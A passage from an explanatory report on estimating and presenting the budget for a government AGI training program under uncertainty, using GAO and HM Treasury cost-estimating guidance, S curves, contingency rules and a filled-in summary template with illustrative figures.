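| Compute that AGI needs | A tenth to ten times the central figure | $111m–$11.1bn | 100 |
| Annual rate (*a*) | 4.5x to 2x | $146m–$8.4bn | 58 |
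| Price-performance (*h*) | 1.49x to no improvement | $560m–$4.1bn | 7 |

*Illustration: central values of $1 trillion of hardware today, a = 3 and h = 1.3.*

GAO says that each range must have a documented source and that varying inputs by an arbitrary percentage is not a valid test. The top bar fails this standard because the factor of ten is invented. A real chart should include a note if its longest bar has the weakest evidence. A tornado chart also can't show the combined effect of errors in several inputs.

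A cumulative probability curve plots each possible budget against the chance that it will be enough. Estimators call this curve an S curve because of its shape. The table lists points from two such curves.

| Chance that the budget is enough | Only the rate uncertain | Rate and requirement both uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.1bn | $1.1bn |
| 70% | $2.5bn | $3.9bn |
| 80% | $4.2bn | $8.3bn |
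| 90% | $8.4bn | $23.8bn |
| Expected cost | $3.9bn | $19.5bn |

*Illustration, with one unknown rate.*

The second source of uncertainty leaves the median budget unchanged but doubles the budget at 80% confidence. A treasury that looks only at the median would not notice the added risk.

A budget at a stated confidence level is one point on this curve, and finance ministries find this form easiest to use. GAO treats no single level as correct, but says that budgeting at the mean is common and that a level of 70% or 80% can suit a high-risk program. In most projects the choice makes little difference. In GAO's example of a fleet of drones, moving from 50% to 80% confidence raises the budget by 7%, from $2.61bn to $2.79bn. For the AGI program with both uncertainties, the same move multiplies the budget by 7.5. According to GAO, the mean is usually between the 55th and 65th percentiles, but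 here it is at the 88th. Budgeting at the mean would give $19.5bn and budgeting at 80% would give $8.3bn, though both are common practices.

The best headline for ministers is the budget at a stated confidence level and the lowest rate of algorithmic progress at which that budget would still be enough. The fan chart should come next, because it shows the dates. The tornado chart is more useful to people deciding which research to fund.

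### What a public budget must show

GAO and HM Treasury both ask for more than a range. GAO wants managers to see the assumptions, the costs by year, the sensitivity tests, the S curve, the confidence level of the point estimate, a comparison with an independent estimate, and any changes since the previous estimate. Another analyst should be able to reproduce the result from the documents. HM Treasury asks officials to calculate switching values, meaning how far an assumption must move before the preferred option stops being good value. The same calculation works for a budget. With the other inputs at their central values, the $8.3bn budget is enough as long as the rate of algorithmic progress averages at least 2.0x.

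British officials must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of planners to expect lower costs and faster delivery than they get. They are supposed to base the correction on how wrong similar forecasts have been, but no AGI program has been finished. HM Treasury's standard figures are a poor substitute. For unusual civil engineering projects, it suggests adding up to 66% to capital costs, which would raise the $1.1bn median to $1.8bn. That budget would have only a 63% chance of being enough, even if the rate of algorithmic progress were the only uncertainty.

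GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* warns that a program's supporters tend to underestimate technical difficulties. In an AGI program, the easiest way to do this is to assume a high value of *a*, because raising it slightly makes almost any target look affordable. Someone outside the program should therefore choose *a*.

The analysis also has to cover the whole budget. GAO criticized the US Census Bureau for analyzing the uncertainty in only 37% of the estimated cost of the 2020 census. An AGI program could cover far less than that if it calculated error bars for its final training runs, which take 4% of the budget in the earlier illustration, but not for its experiments.

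Contingency is money set aside for costs above the central estimate. HM Treasury usually does not give it to the project, because the government as a whole can absorb the risk. That works when overruns are small compared with public spending and unrelated to each other. Here the contingency at 80% confidence is $7.2bn, more than six times the median cost, so the treasury needs to agree in advance when it would release the money. Most of it will be needed late, because within the 80% interval an error in the rate changes the cost by a factor of at most 1.5 after one year and at most 7.6 after five.

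Regular updates reduce this risk. In its review of NASA's Space Launch System rocket, GAO recommended updating the estimates at least once a year. If the AGI program measures its gain after two years, the remaining three years can change the cost by a factor of 3.4 either way, compared with 7.6 for the full five years, even if the planner has learned nothing about the future rate. If the rate is constant but unknown, the first two years also help the planner estimate it, which narrows the interval further.

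The target needs its own error bars if the government defines it by a score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the company's capability index reports each model's score with a 90% interval. The index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. A program that must reach, say, 170 should specify whether the middle or the lower end of its model's interval has to reach that score.

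### A filled-in template

The page below sets out the running example in the form a treasury could ask for. HM Treasury's sample summary table gives ranges as plus or minus a fixed sum, which doesn't work when the upper error is many times the estimate, so the page gives the low and high ends of each range instead.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and base year | December 2026; methods and prices of 2026, adjusted for inflation |
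| Goal | A fixed capability, on tests that the government holds and runs itself; training run at the end of 2031 |
| Costs covered | Hardware for the final training run; experiments, staff, power and running the model have separate pages |
| Requirement with today's methods | $1 trillion of hardware; 80% interval $100bn to $10 trillion; no documented source |
| Stages counted | Pretraining gains only; the requirement already assumes reasoning models, and post-training compute has its own line |
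| Kind of progress | Frontier; switch to a catch-up rate if another developer reaches the goal first |
| Scale assumption | Training runs keep growing; use a lower rate if they do not |
| Annual rate (*a*) | 3x; 80% interval 2x to 4.5x; lognormal |
| Rate path | Constant; tested against 9x after year two ($41m) and 1.5x after year two ($8.9bn) |
| Correlation between years | 1 (one unknown rate) |
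| Price-performance (*h*) | 1.3x a year, kept separate from *a* |
| Median cost | $1.1bn; 80% interval $52m to $24bn |
| Expected cost | $19.5bn |
| Budget requested | $8.3bn, for an 80% chance of being enough |
| Contingency | $7.2bn of the $8.3bn, held by the treasury |
| Lowest rate the budget allows | 2.0x a year, if the requirement is right |
| Date when $8.3bn is enough | Mid-2030; 80% interval autumn 2028 to the end of 2032 |
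| If the cost is higher | Wait up to two years, then return to ministers for a decision |
| Independent estimate | Needed before approval |
| Next re-estimation | December 2027, or as soon as another developer reaches the goal |

*Illustration. The requirement, the interval for the rate and the decisions are invented.*
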